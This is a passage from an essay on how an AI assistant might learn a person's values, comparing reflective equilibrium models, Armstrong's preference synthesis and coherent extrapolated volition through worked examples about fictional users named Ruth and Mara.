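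To stop the background theories from merely repeating the judgements, Daniels also requires them to rest at least partly on other judgements. Suppose Ruth supports her principle with a theory that cravings never show what a person really wants. If she believes the theory only because she already disapproves of her evening cigarettes, it gives the principle no more support than her disapproval did. Daniels compares this requirement to the way scientists check a generalisation against neighbouring theories to tell whether it is a law or only happens to match the observations so far.

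The philosopher Michael DePaul describes a conservative version of the method, in which people revise their judgements only to remove conflicts among them, and give up the ones they hold least firmly. DePaul says that once the starting judgements and their strengths are known, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. DePaul and Knight both prefer a radical version, in which reflection can overturn even the firmest judgement and experiences count as well as arguments. Knight gives the example of a middle-class white man watching a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. To carry out the radical version for Ruth, the assistant would have to predict how she would respond to experiences she has never had.

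The purpose of the result also matters. *Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston, 2010) reports T. M. Scanlon's distinction between a descriptive use of the method, which aims to portray accurately the view someone holds, and a deliberative use, which aims to decide what to believe. A value-learning system begins with the descriptive task. Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral judgement is no reason to think it credible, so the method may produce only a coherent fiction. This standard objection has less force against the descriptive use, because Ruth's confidence is evidence of what she values. The descriptive aim also makes bullet-biting harder to defend. If Ruth is sure that the cigarette with her brother is worth it, a principle that implies the opposite describes her inaccurately.

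### Bullet-biting as a choice of weights

Critics have long complained that nobody says exactly how the adjusting is supposed to go. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer with a formal model that a computer can run. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences, together with their negations and the logical relations among them. An agent has a set of judgements, *C*, and a theory, *T*, which consists of one or more principles. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, score the combination:

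- *Account* is how well the judgements match what the theory implies.
- *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies from how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how far the judgements preserve the ones the agent started with, *C*₀.

The overall score is a weighted sum,

*Z* = *α*ₐ × account + *α*ₛ × systematicity + *α*_f × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. Each measure equals 1 − *x*², and *x* is a different fraction for each. For faithfulness, *x* is the number of starting judgements that the agent has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of questions in the topic. For systematicity, it is one less than the number of principles, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies (counting the principles themselves). For account, the agent adds up penalties and divides by the number of questions. A judgement that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs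 1, and an implication on which the agent has no view costs 0.3.

The agent picks the theory that scores best with the current judgements, then the judgements that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. Neither step can lower the score, and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and judgements, so the process always stops.

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023), an agent starts with three judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone agrees with the first and third judgements but not the second. With weights of 0.55 for account,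 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong.

Ruth's conflict can take the same form. Suppose she starts with three judgements: she shouldn't smoke alone in the evening, she should wear a seat belt, and she should share the cigarette with her brother. The principle "Do nothing to shorten your life" implies the first two and contradicts the third. The topic then has four questions, one for each judgement and one for the principle. She could accept the principle and give up the third judgement, or reject the principle and treat her judgements as three separate rules.

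| | Bite the bullet | Keep all three judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Total with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.913 |
| Total with weights 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.975 | 0.988 |

Under the weights in Freivogel's example, Ruth gives up the cigarette. If 0.30 of the weight moves from systematicity to faithfulness, she keeps it. Account is perfect either way, so its weight doesn't affect the comparison. Biting the bullet lowers her score by 0.0625 × *α*_f and keeping all her judgements lowers it by 0.25 × *α*ₛ, so keeping them is better only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. In these terms, someone who bites bullets readily gives simplicity a high weight and fidelity to cases a low one, and two people could agree about every fact and argument and still differ in these weights.

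A small change in the weights can have a large effect. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to a 2024 report by Andreas Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean, covers a version of the model that doesn't square the penalties. It proves that if account has even slightly more weight than faithfulness, the judgements in every best state fit the theory completely. If faithfulness has slightly more, the agent keeps every starting judgement, including any that are jointly inconsistent. A designer who chose weights of 0.31 and 0.29 might not suspect that swapping them would change the result this much.

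Beisbart and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights. They consider three possibilities: one set of weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium means, the weights might vary with the topic, or each person might set their own. They point out that if people set their own, the method covers more of the ways people really change their minds but gives less specific advice.

Because the model fixes its list of sentences at the start, Ruth can't think of a new principle, such as "do nothing to shorten your life except for the sake of people you love". Counting principles would also be a poor way to score that one, since it is a single principle however many exceptions she adds. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list. The basic model also doesn't record that she cares more about her brother than about seat belts, although they say that weights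 on individual judgements would be easy to add. The measure of systematicity is also flawed, because it gives full marks to any theory with a single principle, even if the principle implies nothing but itself. According to *Trivial Endpoints*, another appendix to the 2024 report, states with just one judgement and one principle make up 0.9% of the best states in the original model and 7–8% in the versions without squaring.

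Eggleston questions the assumption, shared by both of Ruth's options, that a good theory has to agree with her judgements about cases. He proposes that a theory can also be in harmony with a judgement if the theory implies that it is good for the person to hold it. For example, utilitarianism implies that punishing an innocent person could be right in some circumstances, yet a utilitarian might think it best for people to be firmly convinced that it is always wrong. People with close relationships tend to live longer, so Ruth's principle might count in favour of her being someone who puts her brother before her health. This could reconcile her to holding both attitudes, but the assistant still wouldn't know whether to buy the cigarettes.

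Eggleston lists R. M. Hare, J. J. C. Smart and Brandt among the philosophers who would reject an intuition that conflicts with a theory rather than try to reconcile the two. In the model, this is roughly a faithfulness weight of zero. W. D. Ross thought rejecting intuitions in this way was as absurd as asking people to disown their experience of beauty because a theory of beauty required it. Ross seems to be right when the subject is one person's preferences, because a procedure that gave Ruth's own judgements no weight could hardly be said to work out what she wants.

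### Whether the process leads to one answer

Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of their reflection could affect which one they reached. An example from Beisbart and colleagues shows that this can happen without any mistake. The agent starts with five judgements that are consistent but have little to do with one another. If it adopts one available principle, it keeps three of them, reverses a fourth and drops the fifth. If it adopts another, it does the same but keeps a different three. The two outcomes score equally well, and the simulation picks one at random. If the five judgements were Ruth's, the assistant would be choosing at random between two accounts of what she values.

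Beisbart and colleagues then ran the process from 500 random sets of starting judgements, using weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 for account, systematicity and faithfulness. In 95% of cases it ended in a state with the highest possible score. Of those states, 75% were also *full equilibria*, in which the theory's implications match the judgements exactly. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

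Freivogel tested convergence on a larger scale, with 13,000 randomly generated topics and two random sets of starting judgements for each. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to only one. In 2,444 topics, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of those topics (27%).

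Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%, where a pair is compatible if someone could accept both sets of judgements without contradiction. However, 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible, because no simple theory covered both sets of judgements and each agent settled on a different simple theory.

Freivogel also tested the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For each of 30 topics, he ran the process from all 2,186 possible sets of starting judgements. In a typical topic, 870 of these sets led to full equilibria, but only 22 of those equilibria were different. But in all 30 topics, every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium, and so did its negation. The method therefore rules out most combinations of views, but whether it accepts any single view depends on the starting judgements. This makes the choice of starting data,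 which Ruth's assistant faced at the outset, at least as important as the method of reflection.

The later report, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024), compared four versions of the model over a wide range of weights and found less determinacy. According to its chapter *General Ensemble Properties*, 58% of all set-ups had more than one best state, as did 62% of those in the versions with squared penalties. In those versions, giving more weight to systematicity increased the number of best states. Another chapter, *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, compares the states where the process stops with the best states, where it ought to stop. In the original model, 76% of the end points were best states, but the process could reach only 49% of the best states.

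Both figures assume that the agent can survey every possible theory and every possible set of judgements at each step. People more often change their minds about one thing at a time, which is also how Goodman described the method. When the agent in the squared version could change only one sentence per step, 33% of the end points were best states, and the process reached 27% of the best states. An assistant that simulated Ruth's reflection in realistic small steps would therefore usually stop at a position she could still improve by her own standards. If it searched every combination, it would do better by those standards, but she might not recognise how it got there.

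Freivogel and Cacean conclude that the results depend so heavily on the set-up and the weights that no general verdict on the model is possible. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a whole community instead and found that it rarely settled on a small number of equilibria, even though every member was sure to reach one. None of these simulations starts from a real person's values. Beisbart and colleagues ran theirs on a single made-up topic of seven sentences and their negations, and Freivogel generated his topics at random. The results show what the method can do, but the percentages don't estimate how often Ruth would get a unique answer.

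Freivogel thinks the agents in his model come to agree more because the demand for systematicity limits them to a few attractive theories. Defenders of reflective equilibrium can welcome this if they hope moral inquiry will bring people together. It is less welcome in an assistant that serves one person. If two people agree more because favouring simple theories moved both away from their initial views, at least one may have lost something they cared about.

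### Judgements as data points

Defenders of bullet-biting often compare ethics to fitting a curve. Because measurements contain errors, a smooth curve that misses a few points usually predicts new measurements better than one that passes through every point. Judgements about cases contain errors too, because people may be tired or swayed by the wording of a question. Defenders therefore argue that a simple principle that fits most of a person's judgements is likely to be closer to what that person really values than one that also fits the mistaken ones.

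Suppose the assistant asks Ruth how much pay she would need to work late. She says £10 for one hour, £21 for two, £29 for three and £60 for four. A rate of £10 an hour fits the first three answers to within a pound but misses the last by £20. She may not have been concentrating when she gave the last answer, in which case the simple rate is a better guide. But she might miss the last bus if she worked four hours, and have to pay for a taxi. Then £60 is correct, and the simple rate would leave her worse off than if she hadn't worked late.

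The assistant can't tell these explanations apart from the numbers alone, but it can by asking further questions. A slip should disappear if the assistant asks again on another day, whereas a real exception should persist, and Ruth can usually say what it is for. The curve-fitting argument is therefore partly right. Random error is a good reason to distrust a judgement that comes and goes, but a poor reason to overrule one that someone keeps making in different moods and after hearing the opposing principle.

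A judgement could be stable and still be mistaken. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that this is true of many moral intuitions. People object more to pushing someone in front of a trolley than to diverting the trolley, and experiments have found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when they consider cases like pushing. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors could kill at close quarters for millions of years, whereas killing by throwing a switch became possible only recently. He argues that how long ago a way of killing became possible can't matter morally, and concludes that we should stop treating such intuitions as evidence.

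This is a serious challenge to anyone who treats intuitions as evidence of moral truths that hold independently of us. It has less force against preferences. Ruth's affection for her brother presumably has an evolutionary explanation too, but learning it would give her no reason to want his company less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that the method can include Singer's theory as one more background theory. Ruth can hear the explanation and see whether she still makes the judgement. Singer thinks this reply makes the method so accommodating that it is almost empty.

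A deeper limit of the comparison with science is that a scientist assumes the quantity being measured exists apart from the measurements and follows some fairly simple law. If Ruth's judgements are only evidence of what is good for her, then what is good for her could also exist apart from her judgements, though it need not follow a simple law. If her judgements are what make things good for her, there is no independent quantity for them to measure. She may still make judgements that mistakenly depart from her own settled view, but a principle that conflicts with that view can't be more accurate than the view itself.

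Simplicity is easier to defend as a way of dealing with new cases. An assistant that recorded each of Ruth's verdicts as a separate fact could not predict what she would want in a situation she had never considered. Armstrong generalises from partial preferences before combining them because a synthesis that agreed with all of them could still be useless in new cases. So the assistant can reasonably use a simple principle to guess what Ruth thinks about cases she hasn't judged, but it needs a further argument to use that principle to overturn a judgement she has made and stands by.

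### Armstrong on philosophers

Armstrong disagrees with one such argument, that consistency requires it. He says his synthesis is neither a reflective equilibrium nor any other philosophical ideal of what a person's preferences should be. If he applied it to philosophers, the result would probably look more idealised than most people's, with fewer principles and more awkward implications. In his view, this is only because philosophers, and others who have reflected a great deal, strongly want their values to be systematic and are more willing to accept such implications. An accurate synthesis has to respect that wish in people who have it, but Armstrong sees no reason to impose the same tidiness on people who don't.

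There is some evidence that most people differ from philosophers in this respect. Alice Baderin, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that members of the public may have no general moral or political principles, or may have several that conflict, and that their views don't divide along the same lines as philosophers' theories. Some philosophers, including Annette Baier and Bernard Williams, have also opposed the search for a theory to organise our moral judgements. In the index to a later book, Rawls defined reflective equilibrium without mentioning principles, as the state in which judgements "at all levels of generality are in line". Someone could reach that state with a large number of particular judgements that don't conflict.

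The opposing view is that consistency is more than a matter of taste. The traveller who kept paying to swap her tickets lost thirty pounds whether or not she cared about consistency. Knight holds that a judgement involving a logical error doesn't qualify as a considered judgement. And a person who asserts a principle while rejecting something it implies has said two things that can't both be true, which seems to be a problem for anyone, not just philosophers.

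This is persuasive about contradictions, but a person can remove a contradiction without accepting a conclusion that seems wrong to them. In the calculation for Ruth, she is consistent whether she keeps the cigarette and gives up "do nothing to shorten your life" or keeps the principle and gives up the cigarette. The first option just leaves her with three rules instead of one. Consistency requires her to change something, but only a preference for simplicity favours changing the judgement about her brother.

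Armstrong's method turns everyone's preferences into a utility function, even those of people who are content to be inconsistent, so it doesn't leave consistency to each person's meta-preferences. It does let those meta-preferences determine how far to sacrifice particular judgements for general principles. This division seems right, although Armstrong has not shown that everyone's preferences need to be consistent enough to be represented by a single numerical score.

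His remark about philosophers raises a difficulty he doesn't address. A wish for systematic values can be as ill-informed as any other meta-preference. A student who has just discovered utilitarianism may sincerely want to follow it in every case, without having thought about the cases that trouble its critics. If the assistant gave this wish full weight, it would commit the student to implications they have never considered. Armstrong's conditional meta-preferences offer a partial remedy, because the student's wish may really be to follow the theory unless it implies something dreadful.

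### What people do when they see the conflict

It would help to know what people change when someone points out a conflict. The longest-running experiments concern gambling rather than ethics. They test the *independence axiom*, a rule of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage defended. Under this rule, if two options have the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances shouldn't affect the choice between them.

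The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard problem, which uses a draw with a hundred tickets. In the first choice, you can have £1 million whichever ticket comes up, or a gamble that pays £1 million on 89 tickets, £5 million on ten and nothing on one. In the second, you can have £1 million on eleven tickets or £5 million on ten of them, and nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. But the choices differ only in what happens on 89 of the tickets, where both options pay £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. According to the axiom, anyone who takes the certain million should also take the £1 million on eleven tickets.

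Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), gave students problems of this kind, had them read arguments about the axiom, and let them choose again. Most of those who had broken the axiom went on breaking it, treating their judgements about the cases as a reason to doubt the principle. More of them would probably have changed their choices if accepting a clear and well-known principle of consistency were simply part of being rational.

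Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck obtained a different result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They described standard axioms of choice in plain language and asked people which ones they wanted their choices to follow, with a financial incentive to answer truthfully. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke an axiom they had selected, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms, and many revised their lottery choices to comply.

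One of several differences between the experiments bears directly on Armstrong's claim. Slovic and Tversky presented people with a principle and arguments about it, while Nielsen and Rehbeck confronted people with a principle they had already chosen. It makes sense that people give up more for a rule they have endorsed. This supports Armstrong's idea that principles get their authority over a person's choices from that person's own wish to follow them. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were not philosophers, and many of them had this wish, which counts against the suggestion that it is peculiar to philosophers.

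Neither experiment shows what people would do with their moral values. Few people have any attachment to a particular choice between lotteries, so they can revise one easily. Ruth's judgement about her brother, by contrast, is part of a lifelong relationship. The axioms are also purely formal, so someone can satisfy them all while wanting almost anything. An experiment closer to Ruth's case would ask people to endorse a moral principle, show them that it implied something they loved was wrong, and record which they gave up and whether they were still content with that choice a month later.

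Experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman count against leaving the adjusting to experts. They gave professional philosophers and other academics trolley problems in different orders. People who have just judged it wrong to push a man to his death tend to take a harsher view of diverting the trolley than people who consider the diversion first. Philosophers were as susceptible to this effect as the other academics. In the 2015 study, making some participants pause and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case didn't reduce the effect. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or said they had held a stable opinion on it beforehand.

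In an earlier study, they found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is worse for reflective equilibrium than unstable judgements alone would be, because a person could use stable principles to correct unstable judgements. Even if a philosopher brought principles and judgements into perfect agreement, the result could depend on which case came first, a factor that nearly all philosophers would call irrelevant.

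These findings don't show that all moral judgements are so fragile. Trolley problems are artificial, researchers designed them to be difficult, and the participants answered within a single session. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also didn't tell participants that the order had affected their answers, so we don't know how they would have responded. Someone who knows about order effects can try to allow for them, but a person reflecting alone can't consider the same cases for the first time in a different order. An assistant, however, can predict Ruth's response to the same cases in several orders, treat the judgements that stay the same as firm, and ask her about the rest instead of using a principle to settle them.

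## One person put through several procedures

Ruth's assistant has faced these choices one at a time. A numerical example makes it easier to see how they interact. The example uses a fictional person, Mara, whose numbers only illustrate the procedures.

Mara can spend some money on a car, her town's hospice, or nets that protect people from malaria. She cares about her own comfort, loyalty to her town, and impartial help (helping whoever needs it most, wherever they live). The assistant gives each concern a weight, scores each option on every concern, and adds up each option's weighted scores.

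| Concern | Weight | Car | Hospice | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loyalty | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impartial help | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The hospice scores 0.2 for impartial help because it relieves suffering, though less than the nets would for the same money. The totals are 5 for the car, 4.6 for the hospice and 3 for the nets. If the assistant acts on Mara's actual preferences, it buys the car.

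### From the car to the nets

Mara imagines driving the car along the coast, but she will mostly sit in traffic, so the correct comfort score is 0.6. This lowers the car's total to 3, and the hospice now ranks higher, although Mara still cares about the same things.

She also wishes she were more impartial. Let *s* be the strength of this meta-preference, from 0 to 1. Suppose it multiplies the weight of impartial help by (1 + *s*) and the weight of loyalty by (1 − *s*). Then

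hospice = 4(1 − *s*) + 0.6(1 + *s*) = 4.6 − 3.4*s*

nets = 3(1 + *s*) = 3 + 3*s*

and the car stays at 3. The nets win once *s* is above 0.25. Above about 0.47, the hospice ranks below the car as well.

| Procedure | Car | Hospice | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use actual preferences | 5 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Correct the mistake about the car | 3 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Correct it and apply the meta-preference, *s* = 0.3 | 3 | 3.58 | 3.9 |
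| Correct it and apply the meta-preference, *s* = 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Correct it and drop the principle of impartial help | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The steps affect one another. If the assistant applied the meta-preference without correcting the mistake, the car would still score 5, and the nets would win only if *s* were above two thirds. A designer who skips the correction therefore needs a much stronger meta-preference to reach the same result.

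At *s* = 1, Mara has to accept that her loyalty counts for nothing and that a car she will only moderately enjoy ranks above the hospice that looks after her neighbours. She could avoid this by dropping the principle, but then the nets would score 0, as if saving strangers from malaria didn't matter to her. She could also treat her judgement about the hospice as evidence of how impartial she really wants to be. If she is sure, after thinking about malaria, that the hospice should get the money, *s* is probably below 0.25.

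Part of the strange conclusion comes from how the assistant recorded Mara's wish to be impartial. It reduced the weight on her loyalty but not on her comfort, and someone who wants to be impartial presumably doesn't want to favour herself over her neighbours. If the meta-preference also multiplied comfort by (1 − *s*), the totals at *s* = 1 would be 6 for the nets, 1.2 for the hospice and 0 for the car, and the hospice would rank above the car at every value of *s*. Mara would still have to accept that the nets come before the hospice, because the principle does imply that. Before asking someone to accept a strange conclusion, an assistant should check whether the conclusion comes from the way it recorded their wishes.

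### What it is worth to ask

The assistant is unlikely to know *s*. If it knows only that *s* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the hospice and the nets tie, with an expected score of 3.75 each. If it could learn *s* first, it would fund the hospice when *s* was below 0.25 and buy nets when *s* was above 0.25, which would raise the expected score by 0.4, to 4.15.

This is a standard calculation in decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that must decide whether to act on a vague request or ask about it. The value of a question is the expected score of the best action after the answer, minus the expected score of the best action now. The agent asks only if this value exceeds the burden on the user in time and effort. If answering would bother Mara as much as losing 0.5 on her scale, the assistant should pick one of the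 two without asking.

Learning only whether *s* is above 0.25 is worth the same 0.4 as learning its exact value, because the extra precision would never change what the assistant does. Other questions are worth nothing, even if the assistant can't predict the answer. Suppose the car's comfort score could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The car would then score at most 3.5, below the 3.75 the assistant can expect without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the common approach of asking whatever reduces uncertainty most.

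They tested their method on cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When the assistant had examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. However, the users were simulated. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it could ask too many questions when the penalty for each one was high. At the highest penalty in one guessing game, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

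Free information can't lower the expected score, since the assistant could always ignore the answer. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' proof assumes that asking a question leaves the value of each action unchanged. This may be false for questions about values, because asking about an attitude can change it, as in Armstrong's violin example. If the assistant asks Mara whether a stranger's child matters less than a neighbour's, she may become more impartial. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking which of the two gifts she would regret not making.

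### A person with mixed views on population ethics

Armstrong has published a worked example on comparing worlds with different numbers of people. His imaginary person hasn't thought hard about the subject. They vaguely favour total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their total welfare, but also have some egalitarian preferences. They remember many examples of good and bad societies from history, books and films. Their only relevant meta-preference is for simple models.

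The AI predicts how this person would respond to the philosopher Derek Parfit's mere addition argument. The argument starts with a world of very happy people. Adding others whose lives are worth living, without harming anyone, doesn't seem to make the world worse. Making everyone equally well off, while slightly raising total wellbeing, seems to make it better. If we repeat these steps often enough, we reach a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, and the argument implies that this world is better than the first. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Armstrong's person accepts the logic of mere addition but recoils from the conclusion, and from an even worse version in which many people also have terrible lives.

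Armstrong adds three utility functions together, whereas someone who cared only about simplicity might adopt total utilitarianism and accept its unwelcome implications. The first function is total utilitarianism. He gives it some extra weight because the person likes simple models and finds the argument persuasive, but limits that weight because the argument doesn't work on the person's egalitarian preferences. The second function represents those egalitarian preferences. The third fits the remembered examples and is roughly prioritarian, so it gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The sum favours worlds with both high total welfare and high equality. It allows slightly more inequality in return for a large gain in welfare, but rules out worlds that maximise one of these aims and sacrifice the others.

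Armstrong is very reluctant to discard a preference completely and would rather give it a very low weight. He argues that a weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, whereas most imagined AI catastrophes involve a utility function that is too simple. There is also no clear line between good and bad simplicity. Making the synthesis too simple could lose most of what people value, while making it too complicated loses only a little efficiency. For Mara, this counts against both extremes, since *s* = 1 eliminates her loyalty and dropping the principle eliminates her impartial concern.

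Carlsmith is also suspicious of simplicity, and objects to treating values like a curve to be fitted: "Why would we import map-making norms into a domain with no territory?"

A commenter on Armstrong's example pointed out that complexity can be dangerous too. Suppose an AI adds up a thousand weak preferences, each meant to contribute at most 1, but a mistake in one definition lets that preference contribute a million if the AI makes enough paperclips. The AI would then make paperclips. Armstrong agreed, and said that a softened minimum would be safer than a sum. He still thought discarding preferences was a bad idea, and called keeping them necessary but not sufficient. His warning is therefore a good reason to keep Mara's minor concerns, but it doesn't justify adding them without limits.

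The result also depends on which arguments the AI imagines presenting. Armstrong chose these arguments because he and many philosophers find them salient, and he admits the choice is somewhat arbitrary. He found something similar when he ranked the *Star Wars* films for *Preference synthesis illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020). He was sure that *The Empire Strikes Back* was excellent and *The Phantom Menace* was terrible, but most of the order didn't exist in his head until he constructed it. *Rogue One* could have gone in several places, depending on whether he emphasised its story or its characters' emotional development. He says he would have produced a substantially different list in another mood. If Mara is like this, a weight of 4 for loyalty may describe how she answered on one occasion rather than a stable fact about her.

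### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies his synthesis to a simpler mind, a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. The robot prefers a cube in the cube bin to one in the egg bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers the cube bin to the floor, and the floor to the egg bin, with weights of 12 each. These preferences conflict because the last two weights add up to 24, not 20.

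Armstrong first tried adding preferences, but this counted some of them twice. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, recording that they also prefer A to C made the gap between A and C larger, even though the first two preferences already implied it. He therefore looks for the scores that best fit all the stated gaps. For each preference of weight *w*, he takes the difference between *w* and the gap in the scores, squares it and multiplies the result by *w*. He then chooses the scores that make the total as small as possible. With the floor at 0, a cube scores about 10.46 in the right bin and −10.46 in the wrong one, a gap of 20.92, which lies between the conflicting values of 20 and 24.

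The robot's preferences about eggs are weaker, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, so an egg in the right bin scores 8.60. The robot also has a meta-preference, of weight 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This lowers each cube weight by 1 and raises each egg weight by 1, so the scores become about 9.84 for a cube and 9.22 for an egg. A second meta-preference, of weight 2, is that only the bins should matter. It eliminates the robot's preferences about the conveyor belt, which have weights of only 2 and 1.

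These meta-preferences add and subtract weight, whereas Mara's multiplied it. If hers instead moved 1 point of weight from loyalty to impartial help, the nets would win by 4 to the hospice's 3.8, but loyalty would keep three quarters of its weight and the hospice would still rank above the car. Her wish to be more impartial doesn't determine which rule to use.

The robot example also shows how a technical convention can create a preference. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere, so the method gives the two groups the same average score. This gives an egg at the start of the belt a positive score, though the robot has no preference for having it there. Armstrong notes that these values are odd. The robot's second meta-preference happens to remove them, but a person might not have one that does.

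### Scales and sums

Mara's weights have meaning only relative to the scales used for her scores. Her weight of 3 for impartial help applies to a scale on which the good the nets would do scores 1. If the assistant scored the nets 2 and the hospice 0.4 without changing the weight, the nets would win from the start.

One common way to make scores comparable is to divide each by the highest score for that concern. This would undo the correction of Mara's mistake, because the car's comfort score of 0.6 is the highest and would become 1 again. The car would win with 5, ahead of the hospice with 4.6. But the hospice would win if the malaria charity, which is in last place, closed. The hospice would then have the only score for impartial help, so its 0.2 would become 1 and its total would rise to 7.

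*Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) shows that such reversals are a general problem. In one example, candidate A scores 9 and 3 on two criteria, candidate B scores 1 and 8, and the criteria have weights of 2/5 and 3/5. Dividing each score by the highest score on that criterion makes B the winner, by 0.644 to 0.625. Dividing by the total of the scores on that criterion makes A the winner, by 0.524 to 0.476. Anyone who asks people for weights therefore needs to tell them how the calculation will use those weights.

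Armstrong scales each utility function by the difference between the best and worst the person could achieve for it. He says this method isn't particularly elegant, but neither are the alternatives. A commenter objected that two people with identical values would get different weights if one were more capable. Armstrong accepts this, and also that the result depends on when the AI does the scaling. If a goal will be settled tomorrow, its weight will be quite different the day after. These objections seem serious, because people don't usually care less about their town when they become better at earning money.

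In Mara's case, the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.47, the 0.4 gained by asking, and the hospice ranking first after the correction all depend on the scales. But a stronger wish to be impartial improves the nets' position relative to the hospice whatever positive weights she starts with.

Because the scores are added, the assistant will also almost never recommend a compromise. If the benefits are proportional to the money, splitting it equally between the hospice and the nets scores 3.8 after the correction, halfway between 4.6 and 3. A split can never beat the better option, and ties with it only when *s* is exactly 0.25. Tofallis describes the same problem in hiring, where using a weighted sum can mean rejecting a good all-rounder for someone who is excellent at one thing and hopeless at another, whatever the weights.

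He recommends multiplying the scores instead, with the weights as powers. This removes the problem of scales, because changing the units multiplies every option's product by the same amount. If we consider only loyalty and impartial help, the hospice scores 1⁴ × 0.2³ = 0.008, the nets score 0, and the equal split wins with 0.5⁴ × 0.6³ = 0.0135. But if we include comfort, all three score 0, because none of them makes Mara more comfortable. The car also scores 0, because it does nothing for her town. A strict minimum has the same problem, so a designer who rejects addition still has to decide how much a complete failure on one concern should matter.

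In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong proposes that the AI learn how the person actually trades one concern for another, instead of using any such formula chosen in advance, and let the rate change as each concern becomes better satisfied. Mara might value the first thousand pounds for the hospice far more than the tenth. To learn this, the assistant has to predict what she would choose if the hospice already had most of what it needed, or if malaria were almost gone. The assistant would most need her answers about these situations, but they would also be her least reliable, because she has never lived in either.

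## How far the imagined reflection should run

Ruth thought about her smoking for an hour. Suppose the assistant could also predict what she would conclude after a year's thought, or after a thousand years with a faster mind and every book ever written. Each of these Ruths would know more than the one before, but would have less in common with the woman who places the Friday order. The designer has to decide how much reflection to imagine, and what justifies stopping there.

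### Near and distant wishes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a case that needs very little extrapolation. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A and his *volition* is for B. Few people would object, because a Fred who knows where the diamond is differs from the actual Fred by a single fact. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we ask how he would want someone to program one. He would need years of study to answer, his answer could depend on how those years went, and he might not recognise himself in the person who gave it. Some of his present wishes still apply, however. He wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

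Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of what can go wrong. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the present person. It is short if they would readily agree, medium if they would agree only after long education and argument, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.

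Yudkowsky thinks friends should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting what others would want on reflection and too fond of running one another's lives. Yudkowsky makes an exception for very powerful systems. If a genie warned Fred that a wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. An assistant that orders groceries seems much closer to a friend than to a genie.

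### Coherent extrapolated volition for one person

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the goal of an AI acting for all of humanity. To apply this to Ruth alone, the AI would start from a detailed model of her mind and work roughly as follows.

1. It gives the modelled Ruth the relevant facts, as with Fred and the boxes.
2. It lets her think longer and better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week, prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
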